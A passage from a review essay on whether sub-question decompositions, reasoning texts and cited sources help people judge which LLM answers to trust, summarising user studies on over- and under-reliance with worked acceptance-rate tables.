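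How much the reader can safely infer from the repeated name depends on who or what put it there. In factored decomposition, the first sub-answer can affect the second only through the wording of the second sub-question. If the procedure inserted "Neil Bush" into that sub-question because the model had just given that name, the repetition reflects a causal link between the two steps.

When a model writes the sub-questions and answers in one continuous text, a sub-question that repeats an earlier answer is weaker evidence that the model used that answer. The model might have written "Who is Neil Bush's mother?" even without the first sub-answer, because the passage also names him. Readers may also wrongly assume that two answers are independent because their sub-questions do not mention each other, as with the sub-questions about when The Shins and Paramore formed. A model that writes both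 in one text has the first date in its input when it produces the second.

In the silver probes that Xie and colleagues showed to users, the repeated name is no evidence of a causal link, because it was part of the decomposition regardless of what T5 answered.

The link from the sub-answers to the final answer is the hardest to see in any of these displays. "Barbara Bush" is both the last sub-answer and the final answer, so the system seems to have carried the name forward. The system never did this with a probe, and a reader cannot tell whether it did with a continuous text or factored decomposition.

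Even a reader who gets every link right may know little about how the system produced each sub-answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get 42:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The list alone gives readers every intermediate result the program used, but not the rule that combines them. Sub-questions are more informative because they state what each result is supposed to be.

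A search up to October 2026 found no user study that tested whether visible links between sub-questions give people correct beliefs about how a system produced its answer. The closest study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions in six formats. In one format, the model answered sub-questions in order and was given its earlier answers each time. Eleven participants chose this format as the best for understanding how the steps relate. Only a format that begins with a plan got more votes, with 15.

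Yet when participants had to pick the step that introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check, they agreed with one another least when the answer used sub-questions. Agreement was 0.05 for sub-questions and 0.48 for answers that the model gave without any prompt to reason, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The formats also differed in length and wording, so the sub-questions may not have caused the low agreement. Lim and colleagues measured agreement because they considered correct dependencies too hard to define, so participants could have agreed on a wrong step. The researchers also did not ask participants which earlier step a later one relied on.

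*Graphionale* (2026) tested drawing a model's reasoning as a graph, which makes links even more explicit. Compared with plain text, graphs helped people trust answers appropriately on hard verbal problems but made them worse at it on visual puzzles. This study, too, measured how people treated the answers, not what they believed about how the model produced them.

Researchers could test these inferences directly by showing people the Ignite! Learning display and asking what would happen to the final answer if someone replaced "Neil Bush" with "Ken Leonard". They would then make the replacement and compare the result with the predictions. One group could see a display made with probes, and another could see the same words produced by factored decomposition. If both groups expected the answer to change, the visible links would have misled the first group, because editing a sub-answer made with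 probes cannot change the final answer.

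## Whether users trust the right answers

People rely on a system well when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, whatever they believe about how it works. An explanation that increases their trust in the system may not help them do that, because they may accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

### Two acceptance rates

Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. To measure them, researchers have to count separately how often people accept each kind of answer.

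Suppose users who see only a system's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Under-reliance has fallen by 20 points and over-reliance has risen by 20. The table shows the effect over 100 answers for systems of different accuracy.

| Right answers out of 100 | Correct judgments without / with explanation | Wrong answers accepted without / with explanation |
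|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 / 68 | 12 / 18 |
| 50 | 60 / 60 | 20 / 30 |
| 30 | 60 / 52 | 28 / 42 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates is 20 points with or without the explanation, so the explanation has not made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A label reading "this system is reliable" could have had the same effect. With the best of the three systems, users still make more correct judgments when they see the explanation, because most of that system's answers are right. But they also act on 18 wrong answers instead of 12, which could outweigh the gain if the answers concern drug doses.

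A useful explanation widens the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The sub-answers in the experiment by Xie and colleagues did this, since people accepted about 55% of T5's wrong answers instead of 67% and still accepted nearly as many of its right ones. Most other evidence on trust comes from explanations written as paragraphs, reasoning texts and lists of steps.

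### Convincing but wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, found a large increase in over-reliance. In the study, 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true, using claims from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. The workers were split into groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw a short paragraph, not a set of sub-questions, in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons. Another group saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw only the claim.

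| Shown with the claim | Correct judgments, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Because each claim was either true or false, a score of 35% means that people followed ChatGPT's wrong verdict 65% of the time. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

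ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. If people kept judging at the rates in the table, its explanations would help them judge more claims correctly than the Wikipedia paragraphs would, as long as ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. A more accurate system would make explanations more useful on average, but people would be just as likely to follow its remaining mistakes.

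The same problem affects more recent results that give only an average. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required them to evaluate trust. Their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25% when they saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning (again, not sub-questions). These averages combine cases where the reasoning was right with any where it was wrong. Si and colleagues also found a good average, so the gains don't rule out that wrong reasoning misled the volunteers.

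Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated right answers from wrong ones in a larger experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with responses from a fictional model, Theta, that was right half the time. The explanation was a single paragraph, not sub-questions, and the sources were three clickable links.

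| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good explanation should. However, these sources were real and mostly accurate, and links to irrelevant pages might have made Theta look credible without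 helping anyone.

### Reasoning texts and problems people cannot solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation with a display without one. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

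None of the five groups of 25 people saw sub-questions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
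| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the table, reasoning texts raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points. According to the paper's abstract, both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for reasoning texts.

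Part of the confusion comes from what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower among those who saw the full reasoning (41.9%). Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is plausible, but because false trust was highest without an explanation, the results also suggest that every kind of explanation helped these participants to some extent.

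They also say the two-sided arguments were the only display with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. By their own figures, this was also true of the summary.

Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for its main results. The advantage of about seven points for two-sided arguments on wrong answers is therefore uncertain, although Si and colleagues had also found that arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance. In their study, people who saw both sides did not judge claims more accurately than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

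Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model wrote the justifications after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so it had no access to how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of its process. Levy and colleagues warn against this misreading.

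Participants accepted more answers when they found a reasoning text helpful, but they judged a smaller share correctly. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found the text helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

### Contradictions in an explanation

A visible contradiction gives people a reason to doubt an answer even if they know nothing about the subject. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contain one. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

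This resembles the Ignite! Learning display in which the last sub-answer is "Barbara Bush" and the final answer is "Laura Bush". A sub-question display might make such conflicts easier to notice, because the two names appear next to each other instead of in a paragraph. But the contradictions all came from the same three questions, and people may have found the answers to those questions easier to doubt for other reasons. Even when the display showed a contradiction, people accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers.

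A contradiction can also make people reject a right answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people correct answers to simple factual questions, with either sound or flawed reasoning written as ordinary text rather than sub-questions. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California but still reached the correct answer, no.

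People accepted 94% of the right answers with sound reasoning and 86% of the right answers with flawed reasoning. The eight-point drop is under-reliance. A mistake in one step is some evidence against the answer, so the drop isn't unreasonable, but T5's answers with one wrong sub-answer were still right about four times in five. Every participant could see the reasoning or open it, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without it.

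Sun and colleagues also added a sentence in which the model expressed confidence or doubt about its reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers with a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with a doubtful one. The researchers paired both kinds of sentence equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so neither indicated whether the reasoning was right. Acceptance differed more between confident and doubtful sentences than between sound and flawed reasoning. A designer who wants to add a confidence rating to each sub-answer should therefore first test whether the rating tracks accuracy.

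### When a sub-answer is easier to check

Participants in Sun and colleagues' study commented that they wanted reasoning in separate steps so that they could find where an answer went wrong. Splitting an answer up helps only if each part is easier to verify than the whole. This is true of the Ignite! Learning answer, because a user who sees the sub-answers can look up "Neil Bush" and quickly confirm both facts, instead of having to find the businessman and then his mother.

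When the question is whether spiders can help eggplant farmers, a non-expert may find the sub-answer that spiders eat eggplant pests as hard to verify as the original answer, because checking either one requires knowledge of the same insects. Similarly, a sub-answer about the tone of a translated poem may be as open to dispute as the overall verdict on whether the poem is good.

The user also needs either the knowledge to recognise a mistake, or a source and the time to consult it. Otherwise, they can only check whether the sub-answers are consistent with each other.

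Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. When participants did not know how to solve it, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone and 63.6% with the full reasoning. This drop may be due to chance, since few judgments were of problems they knew this well, but it could also mean that an explanation can distract people from what they already know.

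Two studies that used prose explanations instead of sub-questions had similar results. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings shifted when a language model argued for or against an answer, although most people know enough to answer such questions themselves. The title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states its main finding. The researchers used a prompt to condense a long reasoning text from Google's Gemini into a short one that read like thinking in progress, so the effect occurred without people seeing the model's original text.

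These results suggest asking users for their own view before they see the sub-answers. A user who first writes down who they think founded Ignite! Learning would notice when the system disagrees. But this would add work for every question, including the many the user knows nothing about.

### Steps that users can check separately

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) built a display close to the one Sun and colleagues' participants had asked for. A language model solved school arithmetic problems in self-contained steps, each with a goal, the facts it used and a partial result. Users could click on a fact to see which earlier step it came from. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would keep the earlier steps and rewrite the rest. Like sub-questions, the steps were meant to let a reader verify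 each one separately.

In the experiment, 37 people used this display and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought. Each checked four solutions, two of them wrong.

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among people who spotted one | 36% | 60% |

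Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, in one-sided tests for improvement. The separate steps did not make people significantly better or worse at judging or correcting solutions. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The last row includes only participants who recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 who saw the separate steps and 24 of the 43 who saw the ordinary text. The remaining 24 and 19 people must have accepted both wrong solutions, which is further evidence of over-reliance. Average trust was about 6 out of 7 in both groups, even though the system had got half of these problems wrong.

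Length may explain why the steps did not help more. Each step had to repeat the facts needed to understand it, so the model's output was about three times as long as an ordinary chain of thought, partly because of formatting codes that users did not see. Sub-questions also get longer when they repeat context. Repeating Neil Bush's name adds little length, but in a long calculation the repeated context can take longer to read than the original text.

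### Letting users edit the steps

A user who finds a wrong sub-answer may want to correct it instead of rejecting the whole answer. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with tools that write code to analyse data. One tool worked step by step and showed the assumptions behind each piece of code. Another showed all its assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit any of these. A third tool worked like an ordinary chatbot, and users corrected it with follow-up messages. None of the three tools showed sub-questions with answers.

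All 18 participants tried each tool. They felt more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify results. However, they did not complete more tasks successfully or finish faster with those tools. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Schröppel's finding that people can prefer a more structured display without performing better.

Editing may be most useful when a step depends on what the user meant. Before building the tools, Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. The participants used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct an assumption the system had made. Users can make such corrections without an outside source because they know what they want. For example, someone who asks whether LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members could specify the original line-ups, but to correct a member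 count, they would have to know the right number or look it up.

The system also has to use the correction. In the data analysis tools, the edited assumptions guide the code, which produces the result. A language model that writes its final answer from a list of sub-answers may leave that final answer unchanged after a correction, as Somov and colleagues found. A user who sees their correction on the screen could trust a wrong answer more because they believe they have fixed it.

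AI research assistants that list their search queries would give users less to edit, but the list could still show that a search is missing. If an assistant never searched for the co-founders of Ignite! Learning, the user can add that query. The list doesn't show whether the assistant interpreted the results correctly, so the user still has to read the results or sub-answers that link to them.

### What checking costs

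Many people don't check even when it takes one click. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although each received sources for four questions. When participants opened a source, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question and answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. If opening a source caused the whole improvement, people spent about nine and a half extra minutes for each additional correct answer. But the people who opened sources may also have been more careful in general, in which case each additional correct answer took even more time. When Theta was wrong, even those who opened a source answered only 37.0% of the questions correctly.

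Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from language models. About 11% said that they deliberately trusted a model less when the answer mattered more. After experiencing such errors, 49% said their trust had not changed, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. A lasting loss of trust can be as poorly calibrated as no loss, since it may lead people to reject right answers too.

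Sub-answers could save users time by showing them which answers to check. Suppose that 9% of a system's answers are wrong and that a two-minute check catches half of the wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer spends about 44 minutes for each error they catch. If they check only answers that conflict with the sub-answers, and half of those are wrong, they spend eight minutes per error caught. But they would miss every wrong answer that is consistent with its sub-answers, so they should still check any answer that an important decision depends on.
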